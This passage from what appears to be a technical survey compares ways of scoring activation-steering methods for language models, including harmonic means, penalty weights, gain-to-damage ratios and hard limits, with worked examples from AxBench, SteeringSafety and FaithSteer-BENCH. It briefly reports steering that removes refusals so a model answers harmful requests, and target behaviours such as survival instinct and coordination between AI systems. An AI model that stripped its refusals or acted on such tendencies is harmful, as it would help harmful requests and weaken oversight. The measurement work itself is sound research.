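Prompting did best in all four settings, though ReFT-r1 came close at layer 10 of the smaller model. All the scores are low for a scale that goes up to 2, mainly because of the zeros. A response without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so the share of such responses must lie between half the average score and the full average score. That is 8% to 17% for the sparse autoencoder and 45% to 89% for prompting. A gap between two AxBench scores can therefore mean that one method fails completely more often or that its successful responses are less good, and the score alone doesn't show which.

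On the benchmark's public leaderboard, a later method, HyperSteer, averages 0.917, ahead of prompting. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept. Its average covers only the two settings at layer 20, where prompting averaged 0.903, so its lead on the same settings is 0.014, rather than the 0.023 gap between the leaderboard averages. Another trained method, RePS, averaged 0.720 but beat prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, by 0.756 to 0.698. The low scores of sparse autoencoders led to a dispute, and a later entry that filters their features scored about three times as high as the original on the larger model.

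### How judge errors pass into the score

The AxBench judge is only about as reliable as a single human rater. *MetaSteer* (2026) later compared a similar judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one human annotator on 50 steered outputs and reported an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is moderately good, but one annotator and 50 outputs are limited evidence.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports adequate agreement between human raters and a judge on concept and fluency, and weaker agreement on following instructions. In 176 cases the judge gave a 2 where the human raters gave a 1. Most of these responses elaborated on the instruction instead of carrying it out. For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of a belief, and the response defined the word "belief".

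Such errors affect the harmonic mean most at the bottom of the scale. If the other two grades are both 2, raising the relevance grade from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1.5, while raising it from 1 to 2 raises the score only from 1.5 to 2. A disagreement about whether a response is completely irrelevant or barely relevant therefore matters far more than one about whether it is good or very good. An overall correlation between judges and people doesn't show how often they disagree at the bottom of the scale, so a benchmark that uses this rule should report that separately.

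### Ranking the four invented methods

This table combines the invented methods' scores for target behaviour, accuracy and safety in four ways.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.617 | 0.424 | 0.244 | 0.10 |
| Weak | 0.633 | 0.485 | 0.334 | 0.15 |
| Mild | 0.770 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.783 | 0.781 | 0.778 | 0.70 |
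| Strong | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.60 |

Strong scores highest on the arithmetic mean because its near-perfect target score makes up for its low safety. Medium scores highest on the other three. The harmonic mean is also better at penalizing Weak, which avoids damage by hardly steering at all. Weak is 0.44 behind the top score on the harmonic mean but only 0.16 behind on the arithmetic mean.

Medium's lead over Strong on the harmonic mean is small. Strong would take the lead if its safety score were 0.64 instead of 0.60, a difference that could easily arise by chance on a small test set.

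According to the sensitivity formula, a small gain in safety raises Strong's harmonic mean about 2.7 times as much as an equal gain in target behaviour. For Mild, whose weakest score is target behaviour, a small gain there raises the harmonic mean about 2.4 times as much as an equal gain in safety. The rule therefore has no fixed trade-off between target effect and damage. It penalizes damage less for a method that barely steers and more for one that already steers well, which a researcher who considers safety equally important in both cases might not want.

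The harmonic mean also uses raw scores, so it penalizes a method for weaknesses that the unsteered model already had. A method that raised the target score to 1 without changing the model's accuracy of 0.80 or safety of 0.95 would score only 0.908. This doesn't affect a comparison of methods on one model, but it makes scores from different models hard to compare. For this reason, Yang and colleagues subtracted the unsteered model's score in each language when they measured how well steering carries over from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

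### When the choice of mean changes the ranking

The choice of mean looks important in the invented example. Researchers have tested this choice on real benchmarks, but with ordinary model rankings rather than steering methods.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 26 language models by their ability to work with very long texts. It combines three category scores with a harmonic mean so that a model can't do well by excelling in only one category. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54. (The paper gives 50.6, which does not match its own formula.) On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using the arithmetic mean instead barely changed the ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.995 and no model moving more than three places. Using the minimum changed it more, with a rank correlation of 0.945 and one model moving seven places.

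In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) found larger shifts. They scored 42 small models that answer questions about images on seven abilities, including counting objects and following instructions. Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean moved some models by up to ten places. The overall rankings were still similar, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 for the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum.

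Park and Kim score models on seven abilities, one of which is keeping a correct answer when the user pushes back. Gemma-3-4B scored only 0.011 on that ability, and its overall score, the harmonic mean of all seven, was 0.065, the lowest of the 42 models. The arithmetic mean would have been 0.375. The 0.011 score contributes more than 80% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean, so the other six scores hardly affect the result.

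The two benchmarks differ because their scores are correlated to different degrees. If one model is at least as good as another on every score, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and the minimum never rank it lower. These rules can therefore rank two models differently only when each is better on some score, which happens for few pairs when scores tend to rise and fall together. In *ATLAS*, the models' rankings on basic tasks and on realistic applications had a correlation of 0.74. In *PRISM-VLM*, the score for withstanding pushback had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any of the other six scores, which left much more room for the rules to produce different rankings.

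In *ATLAS*, Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with texts of up to a million tokens. The correlation between the basic tasks and the applications rose to 0.88, and the choice of mean mattered less, as expected under the explanation. The largest change in rank fell from seven places to two with the minimum, and from three places to one with the arithmetic mean. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two rankings use the same 26 models and share the results on shorter texts.

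Steering should be more sensitive to the choice than either benchmark, because improving one of its scores tends to worsen another. Yang and colleagues found that stronger steering generally increased both the target effect and the side effects. When two methods are compared, it is therefore common for neither to be better on every score.

But a trade-off doesn't guarantee that the ranking will change. The earlier results of Sprejer and colleagues for Llama-8B provide a test. Dividing their behaviour and coherence scores by 5 puts them on the same scale as accuracy, and the means are then:

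| Method | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Control (unsteered) | 0.704 | 0.674 |
| Prompting and Auto Steer combined | 0.602 | 0.581 |
| Auto Steer | 0.526 | 0.509 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, even though the combined method has the best behaviour score and nearly the worst coherence. It lost so much coherence and accuracy that it scored below the unsteered model even under the arithmetic mean, which penalizes low scores less than the harmonic mean does.

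An approximation shows when the order will change. If a method's scores aren't too far apart, its harmonic mean is roughly

H ≈ A − V / A

where A is the arithmetic mean and V is the variance of the scores, the average squared distance from A. The second term acts as a penalty for uneven scores. Strong's scores run from 0.60 to 0.98, so its penalty is about 0.030. Medium's are closer together, and its penalty is about 0.005. The difference between the penalties, 0.025, is larger than Strong's lead of 0.007 on the arithmetic mean, so the order changes. Two methods swap places when their arithmetic means are close and one method is much more uneven than the other.

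### Choosing which scores go into the mean

The choice of scores can matter more than the choice of mean. This table applies the same harmonic mean to different sets of scores for the invented methods.

| Scores in the harmonic mean | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, accuracy and safety | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.759 |
| The same, with accuracy counted twice | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.766 |
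| The same, with safety counted twice | 0.784 | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Target, and the average of accuracy and safety | 0.705 | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| Target and accuracy only | 0.678 | 0.747 | 0.875 |

A benchmark can unintentionally count accuracy twice by including two tests that measure nearly the same thing. In *PRISM-VLM*, scores for answering one question about an image and for answering several at once had a correlation of 0.95, so general question-answering ability counts twice in the overall score. Park and Kim acknowledge this and treat the second test as an amplifier of the first.

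The fourth row shows the effect of averaging the off-target scores before taking the harmonic mean. Averaging Strong's accuracy of 0.79 with its safety of 0.60 gives a quality of 0.695, so the low safety score never enters the harmonic mean directly. *ATLAS* similarly averages the tests within each category and uses the harmonic mean only across categories, so good scores on three tests in a category can offset much of a failure on the fourth.

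Real results also suggest that the inputs matter more than the choice of mean. In *PRISM-VLM*, the rank correlation with the original ranking stayed at 0.94 or above when the mean was changed, but fell to 0.89 when the test of resistance to pushback was removed and to 0.88 when that test was scored differently. Under the original scoring, a model fails as soon as it changes its answer, even if the user has only asked it to think again. Under the alternative, it fails only if it adopts a false answer that the user suggests. This change raised Gemma-3-4B's score on the test from 0.01 to 0.88, which would raise its overall score from 0.065 to about 0.34. The harmonic mean makes the ranking depend heavily on whether the lowest scores measure the right thing.

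### What the AxBench score leaves out

AxBench doesn't test knowledge or safety, so its score misses damage to either, like the score in the last row of the table above, where Strong wins easily despite its low safety. Yang and colleagues run such tests but leave them all out of their AxBench-style score. A method could make a model much easier to jailbreak and still get a high score.

None of the three grades measures the truth of a response, either. Even the relevance prompt covers only the topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". A fluent, cheerful and completely false account of a topic could score 2 on all three.

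Scoring each response separately also misses repetition across responses. A model steered towards animals might mention a dog every time. *MAxBench* (2026) measures this by having an LLM list every example of the concept across a method's responses and sort the examples into categories where possible. The benchmark then calculates the entropy of each list, which is high when the examples are varied and evenly spread and low when a few dominate.

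For some concepts, the three grades conflict. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) excluded concepts such as punctuation marks from its human study of steered text, because successful steering towards them looks the same as broken text. A method that steered successfully towards such a concept could get 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency, which would make its harmonic mean 0.

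The largest problem is that AxBench rewards a model for mentioning a concept where it doesn't belong. In one example, Wu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to explain natural selection while steering it towards positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. With prompting, the model compared nature to a master artist and then gave a normal explanation involving birds' beaks. The judge gave it 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other grades, so it scored 1.5. With a sparse autoencoder, the model called natural selection a "resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of the participants. A clear, accurate explanation without forced cheerfulness would get 0 for the concept and therefore 0 overall.

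AxBench gives no credit for leaving a concept out when it doesn't fit, because the template that Wu and colleagues use to write steering prompts asks for the concept even when it seems out of context. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can produce a concept on demand. But a company that wants a warmer assistant also needs it to stay businesslike when a user asks for a tax calculation. A benchmark could test for this by including requests where the concept is out of place and grading the model on omitting it.

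## Penalty weights and benefit-to-damage ratios

The harmonic mean trades target effect against damage at a rate that changes from one method to the next, and nobody chooses that rate. A weighted penalty fixes it in advance. The researcher picks a penalty weight *w*, the amount of target effect that the score gives up for one unit of damage, and computes:

Score = gain − *w* × damage

With a penalty weight of 2, a method needs 0.02 of gain to offset every 0.01 of damage. The unsteered model has no gain and no damage, so it scores 0 at every weight, and a method with a negative score is worse than no steering.

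### How the weight decides the winner

The table gives the scores of the four invented methods at four different weights.

| Weight | Weak | Mild | Medium | Strong | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.700 | Strong |
| 2.4 | 0.048 | 0.452 | 0.460 | 0.448 | Medium |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.020 | Mild |
| 30 | 0.020 | −0.100 | −2.300 | −4.520 | Weak |

Every method wins at some weight. To find where the lead passes from Strong to Medium, set their scores equal:

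0.88 − 0.18*w* = 0.70 − 0.10*w*

0.18 = 0.08*w*

*w* = 2.25

Two settings score equally when the penalty weight equals the difference in their gains divided by the difference in their damage. For Medium and Mild, that weight is 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5, and for Mild and Weak it is 0.45 / 0.019, or about 23.7. Strong scores highest below 2.25, Medium from 2.25 to 2.5, Mild from 2.5 to about 23.7, and Weak from there to 50. Above 50, even Weak scores below zero, so the best choice is not to steer.

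Medium won on the harmonic mean, but with a weighted penalty it wins only in a very narrow range of weights. Its damage of 0.10 is halfway between Mild's and Strong's, and its gain of 0.70 is barely above their average of 0.69. If its gain were 0.68, Medium would lose to Mild or Strong at every weight. It might still be an attractive compromise, because neither of them would have both more gain and less damage.

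The crossing points also depend on how the benchmark measures damage. If it uses the root mean square of the losses instead of their average, Strong's damage rises from 0.18 to 0.248, and Medium overtakes Strong at a weight of 1.2 instead of 2.25. At a weight of 2, Medium then wins instead of Strong. A benchmark therefore needs to state how it computes damage as well as the weight it uses.

### Break-even weights in published results

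Researchers can report the break-even weight, at which two methods tie, without choosing a weight themselves. Readers can then decide whether their own weight would be higher or lower. Sprejer and colleagues scored behaviour and coherence on the same 1-to-5 scale, so their results give break-even weights directly. The table compares their two steering methods with simple prompting.

| Model | Method | Behaviour gained | Coherence lost | Break-even weight |
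|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Auto Steer | 0.357 | 2.384 | 0.15 |
| Llama-8B | Prompting and Auto Steer combined | 0.879 | 2.101 | 0.42 |
| Llama-70B | Auto Steer | 0.463 | 1.051 | 0.44 |
| Llama-70B | Prompting and Auto Steer combined | 0.225 | 0.532 | 0.42 |

Steering beats prompting only for someone who would give up a full point of coherence to gain less than half a point of behaviour. Few people would accept that trade, and it leaves out the loss of accuracy. Auto Steer's accuracy was 19.9 percentage points below that of prompting on the 8B model and 13.5 points below on the 70B model. It therefore lost about 56 and 29 points of accuracy, respectively, for each point of behaviour gained, so the ratio on one model is a poor guide to the ratio on another.

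Goyal and Daumé's tuning rule, compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, implicitly gives the penalty a weight of 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, their five methods score between 0 and 0.06 by this rule when the harmful requests are ordinary. When the penalty is instead the loss of safety under adversarial prompts, the scores fall to between −0.15 and −0.20. The break-even weights are then between 0.21 and 0.36, so steering is worthwhile only for a team that values answering one more harmless request roughly three to five times as much as refusing one more harmful request.

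Stating a benchmark's weights also lets others test them. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents at running an online store rather than steering, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its developers recomputed the ranking of seven models with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and again with business results alone. The only change was that GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash when reliability counted for more. Because the composite score is linear, the weights at which the two models tie can be calculated as about 0.59 for business results and about 0.31 for reliability.

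The ranking is stable because the seven models' reliability scores, calculated from the published composites, put them in the same order as their business scores, except for that one pair. The choice of weights, like the choice of mean, matters only when each of two methods scores higher than the other on at least one measure.

### Eleven kinds of damage in one number

A benchmark with many off-target metrics has to combine them into one damage score before it can apply a single penalty weight. Yang and colleagues do this in their suite, SteerScope. Of its 23 methods, eight compute a steering direction from the model's activations or take it from a sparse autoencoder, without further training. Nine train the intervention directly, and two use a second network to produce it from a description of the concept. The other four are two forms of prompting and two forms of fine-tuning.

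They ran all of them on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 pairs of responses as training data, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. The AxBench concept grade, from 0 to 2, measures the target effect. Eleven metrics, which the table groups by subject, measure the damage.

| Subject | Metrics | Share of the damage score |
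|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Judge's fluency grade | 9% |
| Following instructions | Judge's relevance grade; IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions | 18% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | MMLU; SuperGLUE (language understanding); MATH | 27% |
| Social bias | Two scores from BBQ, for questions with and without enough context to answer | 18% |
| Refusals | Attack success rate and false refusal rate on JailbreakBench | 18% |
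| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods | 9% |

For each metric *j*, they calculate the normalized loss:

*dⱼ* = (unsteered score − steered score) / *sⱼ*

Here *sⱼ* is the width of the metric's range, which is 2 for the judge's fluency and relevance grades and 1 for the other nine. Scores such as attack success enter reversed, so a positive *dⱼ* always means damage. They average the losses over concepts for each metric and then take the plain average of the eleven results:

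Composite damage = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *d₁₁*) / 11

A composite of 0.10 means that the metrics fell by an average of a tenth of their ranges.

One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a steering direction and adjusts its strength for each token in every layer. It raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12. Dividing the concept gains by their range of 2 gives 0.60 and 0.65, so A-PSR scores the same as no steering at a penalty weight of about 5.4 on both models.

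The composite doesn't show which metrics the damage affected, but another of their experiments, on a separate set of 50 concepts, gives a hint. In that experiment, A-PSR lowered the 9B model's relevance grade by 0.198 and its fluency grade by 0.104, about 10% and 5% of their ranges. If the losses were similar in the main test, they account for only about a ninth of the composite of 0.12, and most of the damage would be in the nine metrics that AxBench doesn't have.

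### What equal weighting does

Weighting every metric equally gives some kinds of damage more weight than others. Both BBQ scores come from the same 20 questions per concept, but together they count twice as much as truthfulness. The benchmark could instead average the metrics within each of its three main categories (language quality, task capabilities, and safety and reliability) and then average the categories. Fluency, the only metric for language quality, would then count for a third of the total instead of an eleventh. A method that damaged only fluency, by 0.22, would have composite damage of 0.07 instead of 0.02.

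Dividing by the range also wrongly treats the whole range as equally reachable on every metric. A model that goes from perfect fluency to gibberish loses 1.0. A model that scored 0.60 on MMLU and forgets everything can still guess among the four options per question, so its score falls only to about 0.25, a loss of about 0.35. On the suite's version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, guessing gives about 0.50.

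A broken model might even improve on some metrics. Random answers favor no social group, so its bias scores could move towards zero. Gibberish is unlikely to contain usable instructions for a crime, so its attack success rate could fall. The composite counts improvements as negative damage, so they would offset part of the loss of fluency and knowledge.

The two JailbreakBench metrics offset each other in a similar way. Suppose steering makes a model more compliant overall, so that it answers 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 20 points fewer of the harmless ones. The losses are +0.20 and −0.20, which cancel in the composite, as they would for the opposite shift. The composite can therefore fail to reflect a fairly large change in how readily the model refuses, which is one of the main things a safety team would want to monitor.

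Averaging also dilutes severe damage. If a method raises attack success from 5% to 60% and changes nothing else, its composite damage is 0.55 / 11 = 0.05. A method that loses 0.05 on every metric has the same composite, even though the first method makes the model comply with most harmful requests.

Tests that steering doesn't affect make this worse. Suppose the benchmark for the four invented methods gains nine metrics that none of the methods changes. Every damage score shrinks to 2/11 of its old value, so the crossing points become 5.5 times as large, and Strong wins at any weight below about 12.4. At a weight of 5, the winner changes from Mild to Strong, even though the methods are the same. A researcher who wants a large composite gain could make a method look safer by adding tests that it is sure to pass.

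One solution is to give each metric its own weight. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 3 on safety, the scores are 0.42 for Mild, 0.30 for Medium and −0.18 for Strong. Reversing the weights raises Strong to 0.50, the highest score, and leaves Mild and Medium unchanged. Separate weights make the priorities visible, but they require justifying eleven weights instead of one.

### How much the metrics disagree

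The choice of weights can matter because Yang and colleagues got different rankings of the methods when they used eleven different metrics. They took each method at the strength that gave its best AxBench-style score and computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

Agreement was mixed on the 2B model and generally stronger on the 9B model. The paper's hypothesis is that the larger model can solve harder questions, which draw on several abilities at once, so damage to a shared ability lowers several scores together. The smaller model already does badly on some tests, so its scores have less room to fall, which could hide the same effect.

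False refusal was the outlier, probably because steering that weakens a model in other ways can also make it less likely to refuse, which lowers its false refusal rate. Including this metric in a composite score therefore raises a method's score for a change that may be part of the damage. But without the metric, a benchmark cannot detect a method that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Reporting the false refusal rate separately from the composite score avoids both problems.

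Some researchers combine rankings instead of scores. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which introduces a steering method called SKOP, reports each method's average rank across all its steering and general-ability tests. This removes the need to put the tests on a common scale. But every test gets the same weight, so the weight of damage relative to target effect depends on how many tests of each kind are included. Average ranks also don't show how large the differences between methods are.

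For the invented methods, average rank gives a strange result:

| Method | Rank on target | Rank on accuracy | Rank on safety | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Strong | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Mild | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |

Weak has the best average rank, although it hardly steers the model, because two of the three columns measure damage. Its last place on the target affects that average equally whether it trails by 0.01 or by 0.83. The main text of *Don't Lose Focus* also reports that SKOP kept over 95% of the steering effect of the standard version of its technique and reduced the loss of general ability to under 10%. These percentages are more informative than an average rank because they give the size of each effect.

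### Dividing gain by damage

A benefit-to-damage ratio removes the weight altogether. For the invented methods, the ratios of gain to damage are:

| Method | Gain | Damage | Gain / damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.02 | 25 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Strong | 0.88 | 0.18 | 4.9 |

The order by ratio is the reverse of the order by gain. A score of gain − *w* × damage reaches zero when *w* equals gain divided by damage, so the ratio is the weight below which a method scores better than no steering. Weak's ratio of 50 means that steering with Weak is worthwhile even for someone who cares a great deal about damage. Whether Weak is better than Mild depends instead on Mild's extra gain and extra damage, and the two methods score equally at a weight of 23.7.

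*SteeringSafety* divides effectiveness by entanglement for each combination of method, model and target. Effectiveness is the improvement from steering as a share of the largest improvement possible, and entanglement is the root mean square of the off-target changes. Two of the five methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the model's activations, and the other three add one. Its table of ratios covers Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

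| Target | Model | ACE | DIM | CAA | LAT | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Gemma | 5.96 | none | 0.00 | −0.73 | −0.25 |
| Removing refusals | Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | −0.29 | 0.54 |
| Removing refusals | Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Reducing hallucination | Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Reducing hallucination | Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.76 |
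| Reducing hallucination | Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Reducing bias | Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 7.05 | 1.77 |
| Reducing bias | Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 1.42 | 2.13 |
| Reducing bias | Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 8.37 | 5.31 |

DIM has no ratio on Gemma because every candidate direction disturbed the model's ordinary output too much. The highest ratio, 9.68, belongs to a method that makes Qwen answer harmful requests. A high ratio shows that an intervention is precise, whether or not its target is desirable.

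A method that barely changes its target behavior can still get a high ratio. On Qwen, LAT's ratio for reducing bias is 8.37, while DIM's for removing refusals is 4.62. But DIM used up more than half of the available headroom, and no method reached 20% on bias. LAT's entanglement is therefore below 0.20 / 8.37, or about 0.024, and DIM's is above 0.50 / 4.62, or about 0.11. LAT scores higher because it had very little effect on anything, including bias. The developers point out that LAT's high ratios on bias come with low effectiveness, but the ratios alone don't show this.

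The ratio's numerator and denominator also use different scales, which favors targets where the model already does well. Suppose steering raises the target score by 0.03 and changes every off-target score by 0.03. If the target score started at 0.85, the gain is a fifth of the 0.15 headroom, and the ratio is 0.20 / 0.03 = 6.7. If it started at 0.05, the ratio is about 1.1. Unsteered models in this benchmark rarely answer harmful requests but already do well on bias, so ratios for these two targets aren't comparable.

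**The ratio is unstable when damage is near zero.** Weak's damage of 0.001 comes from a safety score of 0.948 against a baseline of 0.950, a difference of two answers in a thousand. A score of 0.949 would give Weak a ratio of 100, while 0.946 would give it 25, the same as Mild. At 0.950 the ratio would be undefined. A slight improvement in safety over the baseline, to 0.951, would make the ratio −100 and put Weak last.

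Entanglement can't be negative, so it avoids that last problem, but small values still cause large swings in the ratio. For smaller versions of Qwen-2.5, *SteeringSafety* reports ratios for DIM on bias of −2.75 with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 with 3 billion and 6.88 with 7 billion. It's hard to know how much of this variation is a real effect of model size and how much comes from dividing one small number by another.

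Yang and colleagues guard against this in another part of their suite. To measure how well steering carries over to other languages, they divide the average improvement in four other languages by the improvement in English, and they report the ratio only when the English improvement is at least 0.1. On the 9B model, the PCA method improved the score by 0.096 in English and 0.143 in the other languages. Its ratio would have been 1.49, the highest of all, but its English improvement fell just short of the cutoff. The cutoff only partly solves the problem, because the highest ratio they report, 1.23, belongs to a linear probe with an English improvement of only 0.21, while A-PSR improved by 1.18 and has a ratio of 0.96.

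**The benefit-to-damage ratio can rank failed methods in the wrong order.** If two methods both make the target behaviour worse by 0.10, but one causes damage of 0.05 and the other 0.50, their ratios are −2 and −0.2, so the method that did ten times as much damage ranks higher. Nine of the 44 ratios in the table above are negative. For hallucination on Gemma, LAT's −0.31 ranks above ACE's −0.96, but the ratio alone can't show whether LAT reduced performance on the target by less or did more damage elsewhere. A weighted penalty avoids this problem because more damage always lowers the score.

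Beneficial side effects can also lower the ratio, because entanglement counts improvements as unintended change. The developers highlight PCA's ratio of 1.76 for hallucination on Llama, the best for that target, and note that PCA also improved some social behaviours. Without those improvements, the ratio would have been higher.

The side-effect score of Chang and colleagues is a ratio that avoids some of these problems. Its denominator is the total movement of the text, including the off-target part, so the score always lies between 0 and 1. For texts that move towards the user's goal, it ranks them in the same order as dividing the intended movement by the unintended. But it ignores direction, so a text that moves the wrong way along the requested dimension gets the same score as one that moves the right way. Their miscalibration score detects this error, and a benchmark that reports ratios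 could also reveal it by publishing the gain next to each one.

### Choosing between a weight and a ratio

The main argument for a weight is that people can see it and disagree with it. A company that builds a medical assistant and a studio that writes comic characters can apply different weights to the same results and explain their choices. If a benchmark publishes its separate scores, readers can apply their own weights, just as *StoreBench* applies its own. Yang and colleagues tested one comparison under randomly drawn weights.

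The main objection to penalty weights is that few people know what weight they want. Someone may be sure that safety matters more than style but have no idea whether the weight should be 2 or 3, and in the invented example that difference changes the winner from Strong to Mild. The right weight also depends on the scale of every metric and on how many metrics the average includes, so a team can't simply copy one from another benchmark.

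A benefit-to-damage ratio doesn't require choosing a penalty weight. If doubling the steering strength doubled both gain and damage, the ratio would stay the same, so it would measure a method's quality independently of steering strength. The ratio is useful for comparing methods with similar gains, but when gains differ widely, it favors whichever method has the least damage per unit of gain, even if that gain is too small to be useful.

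Neither rule sets a limit on damage. Suppose a method reaches the target perfectly, for a gain of 0.90, and leaves accuracy unchanged but lowers safety from 0.95 to 0.05. Its damage is 0.45, so at a weight of 1 it scores 0.45, about nine times Weak's score. Its ratio is 2, which counts as a net benefit even though the model now fails nearly every safety test.

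## Hard limits on lost accuracy and safety

A hard limit, which papers also call a gate or a constraint, is a maximum permitted loss. The researcher sets a limit for each off-target metric, discards every method that exceeds one, and ranks the rest by target effect. For example, the method that lowered safety from 0.95 to 0.05 lost 0.90, so it fails any safety limit below 0.90.

For the four invented methods, the larger of the two losses decides which limits a method passes.

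| Method | Gain | Accuracy lost | Safety lost | Strictest limit it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Strong | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With a limit of 0.05 on each loss, only Weak and Mild pass, and the rule selects Mild because it has the larger gain. At 0.12, Medium also passes and is selected. At 0.40, all of them pass and the rule selects Strong. At 0.001, none pass, so the rule selects the unsteered model.

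Medium wins at every limit from 0.10 up to 0.35, whereas with a penalty it won only at weights between 2.25 and 2.5. Under a hard limit, the method with the most gain among those that pass wins, even if its extra gain is too small to offset its extra damage.

A method that exceeds a hard limit fails however large its gain. At a limit of 0.05, a method that loses 0.06 of safety fails even if its gain is 0.90. Damage below the limit carries no penalty, so at a limit of 0.12, Medium beats Mild although it loses five times as much accuracy and safety. Hard limits therefore suit damage that a team would not accept for any gain, and they work less well for damage that matters a little more with each point lost.

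The limit also has to apply to each metric separately. Strong's average loss is 0.18, so it would pass a 0.20 limit on the average even though its safety fell by 0.35.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies the rule to contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of the difference-in-means method, and looks for the largest change in behaviour that lowers the model's capability by no more than 1%, 3% or 5%. Among settings with any steering, 37.5% met the requirements for both behaviour and capability at the 1% limit and 72.7% did at 3%. Raising the limit to 5% added little.

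### The three gates in FaithSteer-BENCH

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on the target effect as well as on damage. It tests four activation steering methods, CAA, PCA, TopPC and ITI, on six open-weight models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen families. PCA and TopPC use the directions along which activations vary most, while ITI trains a linear classifier and steers perpendicular to its decision boundary. The eight target behaviours include refusal, hallucination, survival instinct and coordination with other AI systems. Each test question offers two answers, one of which matches the target behaviour. Each method uses a single steering strength throughout.

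| Gate | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Average probability of the target answer | At least 0.70 |
| Controllability | Rise in that probability over the unsteered model | At least 0.15 |
| Controllability | Rise in the share of questions where the model picks the target answer | At least 0.05 |
| Controllability | Variance across questions | At most 0.020 |
| Utility | Change in average accuracy on four general tests, including MMLU | No worse than −0.02 |
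| Robustness | Share of the target probability that remains under the worst stress test | At least 0.80 |

The stress tests keep the target behaviour the same and change the prompt or the steering data. They include a role prompt, an instruction to take a fixed stance, relabelled answer options, translation into Chinese, and questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. In another test, Ding and colleagues compute the steering vector from a small fraction of the usual data.

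The thresholds are conservative cutoffs between acceptable and clearly unreliable behaviour, chosen once from the distribution of scores on separate development data. The same cutoffs apply to every method and model.

They report full verdicts only for CAA and ITI, on four models steered on refusal, because only these combinations went through all the stress tests.

| Model | Method | Target probability | Rise over unsteered | Change in general accuracy | Worst share remaining |
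|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | CAA | 0.77 | 0.12 | +0.0150 | 0.662 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | ITI | 0.77 | 0.12 | −0.1125 | 0.662 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | CAA | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.0050 | 0.640 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | ITI | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.0600 | 0.653 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.0175 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.65 | 0.03 | −0.0725 | 0.754 |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.58 | 0.16 | +0.0025 | 0.828 |
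| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.0525 | 0.719 |

None of the eight combinations passed the controllability gate. On the Llama models, the target probability reached 0.70 but rose by less than 0.15, partly because it started at 0.65 or above. On Gemma-7B, it started at 0.42 and rose enough, but stayed below 0.70. The published scores on ordinary prompts cover four models, all four methods and all eight behaviours, and none of those 128 combinations meets all four conditions either. Because no combination passed every gate, Ding and colleagues report which gates each one passed instead of a ranking.

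CAA passed the utility gate on all four models, and ITI failed it on all four. CAA came closest to failing on Qwen2.5-7B, where its loss averaged 0.0175 over the four tests, against a limit of 0.02. Its accuracy on GLUE, the language-understanding test, fell from 0.78 to 0.74, so CAA would have failed if the limit had applied to each test separately.

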